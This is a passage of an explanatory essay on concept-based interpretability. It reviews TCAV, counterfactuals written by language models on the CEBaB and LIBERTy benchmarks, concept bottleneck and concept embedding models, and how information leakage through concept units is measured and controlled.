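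Suppose changing bad food to good changes the output by d, so the reverse edit changes it by −d. When the rest of the network is close to linear, TCAV gives nearly the same list of sensitivities for both reviews. If that list has a cosine similarity of c with d, it has a similarity of −c with −d. The cosine distances are then 1 − c and 1 + c, which average 1 for any c. So this version of TCAV can't do better than chance on a test with equal numbers of edits in each direction. INLP avoids this problem because it moves reviews with opposite values along a direction in opposite ways, by amounts that depend on the review.

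TCAV's estimates also seem too small. Its Euclidean distance of 0.82 is close to its norm difference of 0.78, as we would expect if most of its estimates were near zero. This would also explain why TCAV did fairly well when BERT only had to classify reviews as positive or negative, a result that puzzled the researchers. Many edits leave that classification unchanged, so estimates near zero are often nearly right. TCAV's Euclidean distance was 0.31 in that test, compared with 0.60 for random guesses and 0.19 for the approximate counterfactual.

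The adapted method also doesn't account for how far an edit moves the activations. If the sensitivity is 0.02 and the edit moves the activations 20 units along the CAV, the predicted effect should be about 0.4, but the method gives 0.02. A fairer version would use a vector from bad food to good food, multiply the sensitivity by the typical distance between the two, and reverse the sign for edits from good to bad. The researchers did not test this.

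The CAVs did contain relevant information. A small network given only each review's components along the four CAVs kept more than 90% of the model's accuracy above chance. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about whether the vectors represent the four aspects. It adds to Pfau and colleagues' evidence from images that raw sensitivity poorly predicts the effect of an edit.

### Counterfactuals written by language models

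An analyst without human editors could ask a language model to rewrite the review. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) tested this on the *CEBaB* reviews in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*. They asked ChatGPT to change one aspect and keep the others fixed, then explained a model's prediction by the difference between its outputs for the rewrite and the original. They also trained T5, a smaller language model, on pairs of original and human-edited reviews.

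T5's rewrites had an average error of 0.28 across five models and the three distance measures, compared with 0.30 for ChatGPT with a few examples in its prompt, 0.32 for ChatGPT without examples, and 0.58 for the approximate counterfactual. Averaging the effects of ten rewrites reduced T5's error to 0.24.

Generating rewrites is slow and expensive, so Gat and colleagues developed a faster method that searches for a similar real review instead. They trained a text encoder to place each review close to its correct rewrites and far from rewrites that changed the wrong aspect. This method's error of 0.52 was the lowest of the matching methods but much higher than the error with generated rewrites.

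Gat and colleagues also proposed order-faithfulness, a less demanding standard than an accurate estimate. An explanation meets it if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger true effect. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always meet this standard, while a small change in how the data arise can make any non-causal method fail it. But the proof assumes that the approximations are correct on average, and an analyst would need to check whether a language model's rewrites are correct.

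Comparing rewrites with human edits may not be a strict enough test. People and language models both tend to make small changes to the original, so ChatGPT may have scored well because it edits the way people do. Gat and colleagues built a second benchmark, in which GPT-4 rewrote tweets to sound as if, for example, a teenager or a farmer had written them. ChatGPT's rewrites again did better than matching, with an error of 0.39 against 0.59. But GPT-4 is also an OpenAI model, so this benchmark has the same weakness.

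### LIBERTy: effects from a known causal model

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid human editing by inventing the process that produces the texts. They write equations for how concepts influence each other, draw values for the concepts and have GPT-4o write a text from them. To create a counterfactual, they change one concept, recompute everything that depends on it and generate the text again. They keep the random numbers, the outline and the imaginary author's background the same, and switch off randomness in GPT-4o's choice of words.

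In one of the three datasets, a model reads an interview with a nurse and predicts whether the nurse will experience violence at work. The equation for the nurse's department is

department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise)

Gender is 1 for men and 0 for women, race is 0 for African American nurses, and departments 1 and 2 are intensive care and psychiatry. If the noise is 0.7, an African American man gets 1.6, which rounds to 2, so he works in psychiatry. Changing his gender gives 1.1, which rounds to 1, so the counterfactual nurse is a woman in intensive care. Both the gender and the department in the interview change because gender influences department in this invented world.

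The other datasets contain descriptions of symptoms and personal statements from job applicants. The texts average more than 300 words. Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models, from small fine-tuned ones to Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, both released in 2024. This time, Gemini 1.5 Pro edited the texts. The error is again the average of the three distances, while order-faithfulness is the share of pairs of effects ranked in the correct order.

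| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concepts (ConVecs) | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approximate counterfactual | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Rewrites by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Removing the concept (symptoms only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Rewrites went from clearly the best method to one of the worst. Toker and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the earlier study, conclude that language models had done well on the restaurant reviews by imitating human editing.

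I would give the reversal less weight than that when choosing a method, because the two benchmarks measure different things.

The human editors changed one aspect and kept the rest fixed, whereas LIBERTy also counts how a change affects other concepts. Toker and colleagues told Gemini which concepts might change as a result, but Gemini had no access to the invented equations, while the matching methods drew on texts that followed them. The choice of prompt may also have slightly increased the rewrites' error. Toker and colleagues call theirs the best of four, but in their averages another prompt has a slightly lower error (0.54 against 0.57).

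The winning method's advantage also depends on the model being explained. Its encoder was a fine-tuned DeBERTa, and its error was only 0.16 when the explained model was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa. For GPT-4o, its error was 0.48, not far below the 0.52 for ConVecs.

In LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues also tested concept vectors by using ConceptSHAP with CAVs to rank concepts by their overall importance to a model. This ranking requires neither the direction of an edit nor a common scale. A random ranking would put about half the pairs of concepts in the right order. ConceptSHAP ordered 44% of pairs correctly for the interviews, 33% for the symptoms and 45% for the personal statements, while the best matching method ordered between 78% and 88% correctly. A CAV needs examples without the concept, which makes little sense for concepts like age. Symptoms can be absent, however, and ConceptSHAP did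 worst on them. These results are stronger evidence against ConceptSHAP than those from the restaurant reviews, but they don't test TCAV's own score.

Researchers can also use the same texts to test directly what a model responds to. When Toker and colleagues changed the race, gender or age of job applicants, GPT-4o's output changed less than the fine-tuned models' output did. They suggest its developers trained it to ignore such characteristics. That may be part of the reason, but GPT-4o also responded less than the fine-tuned DeBERTa to education, volunteering and certificates, which an employer might want it to consider.

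*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses causal concept effects to check the explanations language models give for their own answers. It changes concepts in a question, estimates their effects from the model's new answers, and compares them with the effects the model's explanations imply. It also reports a 90% credible interval for each effect.

### What edited texts cannot settle

An edit can change more than its label suggests. One edit pair in *CEBaB* is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The labels differ only on ambiance, with a negative opinion in the first sentence and none in the second. Readers gave the sentences one star and five stars, and a model whose predictions change as much would seem to depend heavily on ambiance. Another edit, meant to make the opinion of the food negative, describes it as "disgusting and very unreasonable". "Unreasonable"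 probably refers to the price, which *CEBaB* doesn't label.

Gat and colleagues used classifiers to discard rewrites that had changed another aspect. This helps only with labeled aspects, and only to the extent that the classifiers are accurate.

Editors also carry out the same instruction differently. *CEBaB* contains two edits for each of 176 combinations of a review and a goal. Readers' ratings of the two edits usually differed by no more than one star, but a one-star difference is larger than the average effect for restaurant noise, which is 0.72 stars. Even a perfect explanation of the average effect would therefore have some error on individual edits.

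Whether changing a second concept is a mistake can depend on the question. Gat and colleagues describe a patient whose cough causes a sore throat. An editor should remove the cough and leave the sore throat to find out how a diagnostic model responds to the word "cough", but may have to remove both to find out how the diagnosis would differ if the patient had never had the cough. The analyst can't tell from the edited texts which comparison is right, and so has to decide beforehand how the concepts influence each other.

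Editing a review shows whether the model's output changes, but not what happens inside the model. If removing a complaint about the food raises the predicted rating, the model may represent food quality as a concept, or it may respond to words like "terrible" wherever they occur. Distinguishing these possibilities requires further edits that vary the wording separately from the concept, or an examination of the activations.

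## The first concept bottleneck models: bird species and knee X-rays

An analyst can test whether a concept bottleneck model's output depends on a concept by changing that concept's value and recomputing the output. This doesn't require rewriting the input or searching the activations for a direction for the concept.

Researchers had built models like this for recognising faces and animals by 2009, but neural networks that predict the answer directly from the input soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) returned to the idea with modern image networks and tested how much accuracy models lose by using it.

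### Two losses and three ways to train

A designer turns an ordinary network into a bottleneck model by giving one layer exactly one unit per concept and training those units to match concept labels. As before, h computes the concept values and g computes the output from them. Each training example i consists of an input xᵢ, its concept labels cᵢ and the correct output yᵢ.

Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as predictions move away from the labels. Here there are two. L_C compares the concept values with the concept labels, added up over all concepts, and L_Y compares the output with the correct answer. Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways:

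- Independent: h minimises Σ L_C(h(xᵢ), cᵢ), and g separately minimises Σ L_Y(g(cᵢ), yᵢ).
- Sequential: h is the same as above, and g then minimises Σ L_Y(g(h(xᵢ)), yᵢ).
- Joint: h and g together minimise Σ [L_Y(g(h(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ L_C(h(xᵢ), cᵢ)].

Suppose a white throat perfectly distinguishes two species, but h recognises white throats only 60% of the time. With independent training, g learns only from correct concept labels, so it relies on the throat as if h never made mistakes. If g is instead trained sequentially, on h's predictions, it can learn to give more weight to a less informative feature that h recognises better.

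With joint training, errors in the output also change h, so a concept unit can drift away from its label if the drift improves the final answer. A larger λ penalizes this drift more. At λ = 0 the concept labels have no effect and the model is an ordinary network, while a very large λ gives nearly the same result as sequential training. The drift is one source of leakage, which the next section covers.

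### Accuracy on birds and knees

The bird task used 11,788 photographs of 200 species from the CUB dataset, with 112 yes-or-no concepts about features such as wing colour and beak shape. Crowdworkers had labelled each photograph, but they often disagreed; one might call a belly red and another reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote for each species. If the workers marked more than half of the crows as having black wings, every crow got the label "black wings".

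The other task was to grade the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. The 10 concepts described signs such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The knee errors below are root mean square errors, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large mistakes.

| Model | Error in knee grade | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
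| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. Radiologists use the same signs as the bottleneck to assign the grade, so this task suits it unusually well. On the bird images, the joint model's accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of the ordinary network's, but the other two bottleneck models were more than 6 points behind.

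The bottlenecks also recognised the concepts better than linear probes on the ordinary network. They got 3% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 9% for the probes. Most attributes are absent from most birds, so even a model that always predicted "absent" would have a fairly low error. The F1 scores are therefore more informative, at 0.92 for the bottlenecks and 0.77 for the probes. Koh and colleagues conclude that designers who know which concepts matter should train them into the model instead of hoping to find them there afterwards.

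A bottleneck can also protect against misleading clues. In another experiment, each species appeared against its own type of background in training, such as a forest path, and a different type in the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misclassified 48%. Many species share a concept like "black wings", so each concept appeared against many backgrounds in training. Koh and colleagues don't expect every set of concepts to give this advantage.

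### Correcting one concept

Suppose a linear output layer distinguishes Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows using three concepts, and a positive logit means "Savannah". One photograph shows a clearly striped chest, but the model gives "striped chest" a value of only 0.1, and a person corrects it to 1.

| Concept | Weight | Value before | Contribution | Value after | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
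| Striped chest | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| White throat | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Constant | | | −1 | | −1 |
| **Logit** | | | **−0.6** | | **2.1** |

The probability of "Savannah" rises from 35% to 89%, and the answer changes. The logit rises by the weight times the change in value, 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. Unlike a TCAV sensitivity, this increase is the exact effect of the whole change on the model's output.

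The effect of correcting a concept is still an effect inside the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which could help a model predict arthritis even if swelling does not cause the disease. Correcting the model's value for swelling can improve its prediction, but reducing the patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis.

On the knee X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also made the bird models substantially more accurate, but only after several groups of related concepts, such as all the wing colours, had the right values.

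A program made the corrections in these tests by copying the correct values from the labels, with no people involved. This probably makes the gains look larger than they would be in practice. The bird labels describe the species, so a correction gives the model information about the right answer even when the individual bird looks different. Koh and colleagues restricted corrections to visible body parts and still call the results optimistic. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) points out that the majority vote introduces artifacts, although it was meant to reduce noise.

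The knee labels have a similar problem. For most of the signs, the project that collected the X-rays recorded values only for patients who had clear arthritis in at least one knee at some point. Koh and colleagues set the values for everyone else to zero. A corrected value above zero therefore also shows that the patient had clear arthritis at some point.

Correct concept values can increase a model's error. Suppose h gives striped chests a value of 0.6 and plain ones 0.4. An output layer trained on those values needs a large weight to use the small difference, so correcting a striped chest's value to 1 moves the logit much further than any striped chest did in training. This may be why the independent models, whose output layers had trained on true labels, were the most accurate once every concept was correct. In a joint knee model with a low λ, the concept values matched their labels poorly,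 and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

A set of named concepts is complete for a task if the concepts are enough to make the prediction. If two species have the same values for all 112 concepts, a strict bottleneck has to give them the same logits, even if they look very different.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues created this problem on purpose in *Concept Embedding Models* (2022). They took eight yes-or-no attributes of celebrity photographs and made each of the 256 possible combinations a class, but gave the models only six of the attributes as concepts. Even a model that recognised all six perfectly would have to choose among four classes for each photograph. It would be right 25% of the time if the two missing attributes were evenly split and unrelated to the rest. The strict bottlenecks reached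 24% and 25%, but they also made mistakes on the six concepts, so the match with this calculation is probably a coincidence. An ordinary network reached only 27%, so the missing concepts were not the main difficulty here.

Completeness also depends on the output layer. In a toy task from the same paper, the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts fully determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them can separate "exactly one" from "both or neither". The strict bottlenecks, which had linear output layers, were right 51% of the time, which is about chance. A more complex output layer would solve the task, but people could no longer read each concept's role from a single weight.

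To recover the lost accuracy, designers can add unnamed units to the bottleneck. In the celebrity task, such a hybrid reached 30% accuracy, but correcting its concepts had little effect on that figure because the output layer could get the same information from the unnamed units. When Koh and colleagues suggested a side channel around the bottleneck as a possible extension in 2020, they warned that it might also carry the concept someone is trying to correct.

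### Concept embeddings

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave each concept more room instead. Their concept embedding model computes two vectors per concept from the input, v⁺ for when the concept is present and v⁻ for when it is absent. It also computes the probability p that the concept is present, and passes a mixture to the output layer:

v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

If v⁺ is (2, 1), v⁻ is (0, 3) and p is 0.1, the mixture is (0.2, 2.8). A person who sees that the concept is present can set p to 1, and the output layer then receives (2, 1). To prepare the model for such corrections, the researchers randomly replaced each concept's p with its true label a quarter of the time during training.

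The design classified 77% of the birds correctly, compared with 73% for an ordinary network of the same capacity and 67% and 73% for two strict bottlenecks. Its accuracy was 31% on the celebrities and 99% on the toy task. Unlike the hybrid, it became more accurate when the researchers corrected its concepts.

The output layer in the toy task was still linear, so if v⁺ and v⁻ had been the same for every input, the logit would have been a weighted sum of the two probabilities, which cannot solve the task. The vectors for one concept must therefore have used the extra room to carry information about the other concept or about the answer.

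The bird results suggest the same. Models trained with only 28 of the 112 concepts were almost as accurate as those trained with all of them (76.8% against 77.1%). A linear probe could predict the other 84 concepts from the vectors for those 28 with 94% accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues regard this as evidence that the vectors are interpretable, but it is also evidence that a vector named "white wings" contains much more than whether the wings are white.

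They also see the model's tolerance of a few wrong corrections as a strength, since people make mistakes. They suggest that the vector for the wrong state still carries useful information about the task. But if the predicted species stays the same after someone sets several of a bird's concepts to the wrong values, those values explain less of the prediction than the architecture implies. The probabilities shown to the user leave out whatever else the vectors contain.

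### Building a bottleneck from concept activation vectors

All these models need concept labels for their training data, and few datasets have them. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a network that someone has already trained. They find a CAV for each concept as in TCAV, using a linear classifier and 50 pairs of example pictures, which can come from a different dataset. For a picture with activations a, the value of concept i is then its component along the CAV vᵢ:

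sᵢ = (a · vᵢ) / ‖vᵢ‖²

where ‖vᵢ‖ is the length of the CAV. They train a new linear output layer on these values, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero. If the network was trained on pictures together with captions, the analyst doesn't need example pictures, because the network's text half can turn the word "stripes" into a vector.

When the concepts aren't enough, Yuksekgonul and colleagues freeze the bottleneck and fit a second linear layer on all the activations to correct its remaining errors. In the table below, the skin cancer figures are the probability that a malignant lesion gets a higher score than a benign one. The other figures are the share of pictures classified correctly.

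| Task | Concepts | Original network | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of everyday things | 170 | 70% | 52% | 68% |
| Bird species | 112 | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Skin cancer | 8 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The method combines the two strategies from the first section. The analyst finds the concepts after training, as in TCAV, but the new model's output depends on them by construction, so the explanation applies to the new model. The two models must disagree on many of the everyday things, and in those cases the bottleneck's weights do not explain what the original network did.

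Any entanglement in the CAVs also carries over to the values, and good accuracy doesn't rule this out. The skin-cancer network had already learned to separate malignant from benign lesions, so its activations may differ between the two along many directions, and eight arbitrary directions might have kept much of its accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues got sensible-looking scores for melanoma from CAVs that barely detected their concepts, which is a reason to check each vector before trusting its name.

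People can act on what they find in a concept bottleneck model, which is an advantage over TCAV. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained models on pictures in which one class always appeared with a misleading clue, such as keyboards with a cat, and tested them on pictures without the clue. Thirty volunteers, mostly from machine learning, saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and deleted those that made no sense, taking about 34 seconds per model. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62% to 72% on average, while deleting the same number of concepts at random reduced it to 60%. Retraining on pictures without the clue raised accuracy to 82%, but requires such pictures.

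In a similar experiment without volunteers, the researchers deleted the misleading concept themselves and rescaled the other weights. This raised accuracy by 9 points in the strict bottleneck and 6 points in the version with a side channel, where some information about the concept probably remained.

### Do people make better decisions?

The volunteers were repairing models, but bottlenecks were originally meant to let a radiologist or birdwatcher inspect the concepts behind a single prediction and correct them. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this on 705 people.

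In one study, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 participants classified photographs as Savannah or Le Conte's sparrows. Each person judged ten items in one of four conditions: without help, with the model's answer, with its answer and six concepts, or with six concepts they could switch on and off to see whether the answer changed. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request". The model was right on eight of the ten items. Participants did not learn during the task whether their answers were correct.

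| Support | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people with access to the concepts did significantly better than people without help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the answer. For the sparrows, the answer alone gave no significant improvement over no help. That doesn't show that the concepts were what helped, because a direct comparison found no significant difference between having the concepts and seeing only the answer. The clearest sign that seeing concepts helped came from emails that the model misjudged. People judged 68% of these correctly with fixed concepts and 55% with the answer alone, a difference that only just reached significance.

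Participants changed wrong concept values more often than right ones. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. For emails, they changed 22% and 9%. But about a third of the people who could change concepts never did.

When Bogani and colleagues left those people out, accuracy on the sparrows rose to 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone (p = 0.049). They take this as evidence that interaction helps. But the people who clicked may have been more careful, and the researchers could not make the same selection among those who saw only the answer. They think this is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement in the email study. Their supplementary tables weaken that argument, since the odds of a correct judgement with changeable concepts in the email study rose from 1.65 to 2.04 times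 the odds without help after the exclusion.

The researchers excluded 38% of participants from the sparrow study, mainly for failing attention checks, but this is less of a concern because most of those who failed had been working without help. If inattentive people also classify birds badly, removing them made the unaided group look better and the model's benefit look smaller.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks help when people find the task difficult, when the concepts are easy to identify and when people interact with them. The first two conditions come from comparing two studies that also differed in other ways, including the quality of the concept values. The researchers had checked by hand that every sparrow concept was clearly visible in the photographs, because CUB labels a bird's chest as striped even if the picture shows it from behind. But the email model detected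 only 24% of the reply requests in its test set and 7% of the requests to open an attachment. Participants may have gained little from the email concepts because the concepts were subjective, as the researchers suggest, or because the model often got them wrong.

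## Information leakage: predicting odd and even digits from irrelevant concepts

A concept unit can help a model predict the right answer even if the concept is irrelevant to the task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* with a model that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Its bottleneck had only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the true value of both concepts was always 0. Half of the remaining digits were odd, so a model that knew only the true concept values would be right 50% of the time, but this model was right 69% of the time.

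The additional information in the concept units is called leakage. Researchers had already seen it in jointly trained models. But Mahinpei and colleagues trained their models sequentially, so the concept units had not been trained to distinguish odd from even digits before the second network learned to use them.

### How the concept values carry the answer

The units can output any value between 0 and 1. For an image that shows neither a 4 nor a 5, the network might output 0.01 or 0.03, depending on how far the image lies from its learned boundary for the concept. Different digits tend to lie at different distances, so the second network can learn which small values go with odd digits.

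The network gave a 9 a higher value for "is a 4" than it gave a 0, even though it had never seen a 4 and so can't have learned what one looks like. It had only learned to output low values, and how low they were still varied with the image. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the values of both units roughly followed the direction along which the images differ most (correlations of −0.72 and −0.67). An image's position along that direction is enough to predict whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

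Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues ran a similar test without 3s and 4s in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). Accuracy was 67% with graded values and 50.5% when they rounded the values to 0 or 1. When they put the 3s and 4s back, the rounded values gave 60% accuracy, as expected if the model classifies two of the ten digits correctly and does no better than chance on the other eight.

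### Measuring leakage in bits

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the information about the answer y that the predicted concept values ĉ contain beyond the true values c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows the true concept values. H(y | ĉ, c) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the predicted values. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

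Suppose a model has one concept whose true value is always 0, and its unit outputs 0.1 for odd digits and 0.2 for even ones. If the two classes are equally common, H(y | c) is 1 bit. The predicted value determines the class, so H(y | ĉ, c) is 0 and the leakage is 1 bit, the maximum for a binary label. A test of concept accuracy would not detect this leakage, because both outputs are below 0.5 and count as a correct "no".

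In the original digit experiment, the leakage was at least 0.11 bits, because a prediction that is wrong 31% of the time leaves at most 0.89 bits of uncertainty.

The formula measures the information available in the concept values, not how much of it the output layer uses. Concept values of 0.1 and 0.1001 would also leak 1 bit, although an output layer would need very large weights to use the difference.

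The formula also treats the concept labels as correct. Ragkousis and Parbhoo look for leakage by training a decision tree on the true labels and checking whether the graded values can split any of its final groups further. In one group, the tree could not distinguish red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers by their labels, but the graded value for "solid breast pattern" separated them. It was below 0.7 for red-bellied woodpeckers and usually higher for red-headed ones. The measure counts this as leakage whether the unit encoded the species or picked up a real difference in the breast that the labels leave out.

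### Leakage of the answer and leakage between concepts

In the digit experiment, the concept units leaked information about the answer. A unit can also leak information about another concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for bottleneck models, measures these two kinds of leakage separately. It defines concept-task leakage as how much more information a predicted concept gives about the answer than the concept's true value does. Interconcept leakage is how much more information two predicted concepts give about each other than their true values do.

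Mahinpei and colleagues drew three independent numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and trained models to predict whether at least two were positive. The bottleneck had units for only the first two signs. If those signs agree, they determine the answer; if they differ, the answer depends on the third number. The two true signs alone therefore allow at most 75% accuracy, but jointly trained models exceeded 90%.

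They did so by encoding the missing sign in the two named units. Each unit gave a higher value to an example with a positive third number than to one with a negative third number about 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. Even when all three signs had their own labelled units, each unit contained some information about the other two signs (63% to 67%).

A low leakage score can be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters*, one design scored almost zero on both measures because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

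### Yes-or-no values and independent training

The simplest remedy is to round each concept value to 0 or 1 before the output layer receives it. This removed the leakage in Lockhart and colleagues' digit test, but it also discards the model's uncertainty, which can be useful. In one of their artificial datasets, the concept was ambiguous in examples of one class but not the other. Accuracy was 52% with rounded values and almost 100% with unrounded ones.

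To keep the uncertainty, they ran the concept network many times with random units switched off, rounded each result, and averaged the rounded results. Accuracy rose to 95% on the ambiguous data and stayed at 50% on the digits. But the average is also a graded value, so in principle it could leak information too.

Rounding doesn't prevent all leakage. If a unit wrongly outputs 1 for every even digit and 0 for every odd one, its yes-or-no values still leak 1 bit.

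Good accuracy with yes-or-no concept values does not show that the concepts are relevant. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by dividing the space of possible images with random planes, then used them to tell odd from even among the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with graded values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% |
| 10 | 73% | 83% |
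| 100 | 78% | 92% |

By the formula above, correct yes-or-no values leak nothing, since they are the true values. But a hundred meaningless facts about an image can contain a lot of information about which digit it shows.

In independent training, the output layer learns from the true concept labels, so it cannot learn a code in the graded values. In the digit experiment, its training inputs would all have been zeros, and it would have learned nothing about odd and even. However, the concept network's outputs still contain the leaked information, and small differences between them can affect the answer.

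Independent training can produce much less accurate models than joint training. Ragkousis and Parbhoo trained models to recognise digits from six properties of their shape, such as thickness and slant, each classed as small, medium or large. Independent training gave 45% accuracy and joint training up to 98%. In the joint model, the share of correct concept values fell from 90% to 83%, so the units named after thickness and slant now partly encoded the digit.

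The paper's compromise allows graded values only in the groups that the true labels cannot split further. This shows where the leakage is, but when the list of bird concepts was incomplete, it raised accuracy only from 46.5% to 47.4%. A tree that could use graded values everywhere reached 55.6%.

### Decorrelated units

Another approach is to train the units so that their values are uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues tested one such method, concept whitening, on the digits 1 to 6. The model had to recognise digits below 4, with labelled concepts for "is a 1" and "is a 2" but not for "is a 3". The units passed the method's own purity tests, but a separate network could identify any of the three digits from any single unit with over 95% accuracy.

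Part of the reason is that each unit was a grid of numbers, while the purity tests used only one summary number per unit. Also, uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. If a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, it is uncorrelated with its square but determines the square completely. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest penalising every kind of dependence instead, if the concepts are independent. For concepts that do occur together, such as beards and moustaches, that penalty would discourage accurate values.

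### Modelling the missing concepts

In joint training, units leak most when the named concepts are not enough for the task, so a designer could add unnamed units to represent whatever is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this in the task with three signs. The extra unit did not reliably learn the missing sign, and the named units still contained information about it.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) combines a side channel with yes-or-no values. The named units learn only from their concept labels, and a few unnamed yes-or-no units learn whatever else helps predict the answer. The model also predicts the concepts one after another, so it can learn, for example, that an animal with fur has no scales. Havasi and colleagues report that these models were about as accurate as leaky ones, predicted concepts better and responded better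 to corrections.

They also measure how complete the named concepts are:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

C is the share of the available information about the answer that the true concepts contain. It is 0.5 in the task with three signs, where knowing two of the signs removes half of the 1 bit of uncertainty, and 0 in the digit experiment.

The unnamed units may not correspond to anything people can name. A user who wants a prediction based only on the named concepts can have the model average over the possible values of the side channel, but then loses the accuracy the side channel added. Ragkousis and Parbhoo share Koh and colleagues' concern that a side channel can encode the named concepts.

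### Concepts labelled by foundation models

All these experiments used concept labels that were already provided. Many newer bottlenecks get their labels from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, which scores how well each picture matches a phrase such as "wearing a necktie". Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested whether the resulting units represent the concepts they are named after.

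Their measure of leakage, LEAK, starts by ranking the concepts from least to most correlated with the answer. For each number ℓ from 1 to k, they train one linear classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the predicted values. If F_true and F_pred are the classifiers' F1 scores, then

gap(ℓ) = F_pred(ℓ) − F_true(ℓ)

LEAK = average of max(gap(ℓ), 0) / (1 − average of F_true(ℓ))

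Suppose there are three concepts, and the F1 scores are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 with true values and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85 with predicted values. The predicted values score 0.2 higher on the first two concepts and lower on the third, which counts as 0, so the average gap is 0.13. The average score with true values is 0.67, so LEAK is 0.13 / (1 − 0.67) = 0.4. A LEAK of 0 means the predicted values never did better than the true ones.

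Debole and colleagues used three tasks: finding a red pill-shaped object in computer-generated scenes, predicting the gender of celebrities from 39 other attributes, and recognising bird species. Every model used the same concepts as the expert labels. The table gives LEAK, with the F1 score for the final answer in brackets.

| Source of concept values | Shapes | Celebrities | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
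| Expert labels | 0.18 (0.99) | 0.41 (0.95) | 0.10 (0.69) |
| LLaVA's yes-or-no answers | 0.14 (0.54) | 0.99 (0.95) | 0.02 (0.66) |
| CLIP's scores, used directly | 0.81 (0.76) | 0.42 (0.97) | 0.01 (0.27) |
| Network trained on CLIP's scores | 0.64 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.99) | 0.01 (0.68) |
| Grounding DINO's detections | 0.06 (0.52) | 0.92 (0.98) | 0.02 (0.60) |

Labels from foundation models did not always lead to more leakage, and on the bird data the model trained on expert labels leaked the most. Low leakage scores aren't necessarily good, since the units trained on Grounding DINO's shape detections leaked little but were nearly useless for finding the red pill.

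A model can give correct answers using concepts that don't match their names. A network trained on CLIP's scores found the red pill with an F1 score of 0.96, but when CLIP marked a concept as present in these scenes, it was right only about a third of the time. LEAK cannot distinguish a concept unit that represents its own concept plus something else from one that represents a different concept altogether.

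Label quality varied a lot by task. Grounding DINO's labels for birds had 97% precision and found 90% of the concepts present, while the best labels for celebrities were below 70% on both measures. Debole and colleagues also report lower concept accuracy with foundation-model labels. Those figures are hard to interpret because many are far below 0.5, which is what guessing would score on the measure the paper names.

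### The case for some leakage

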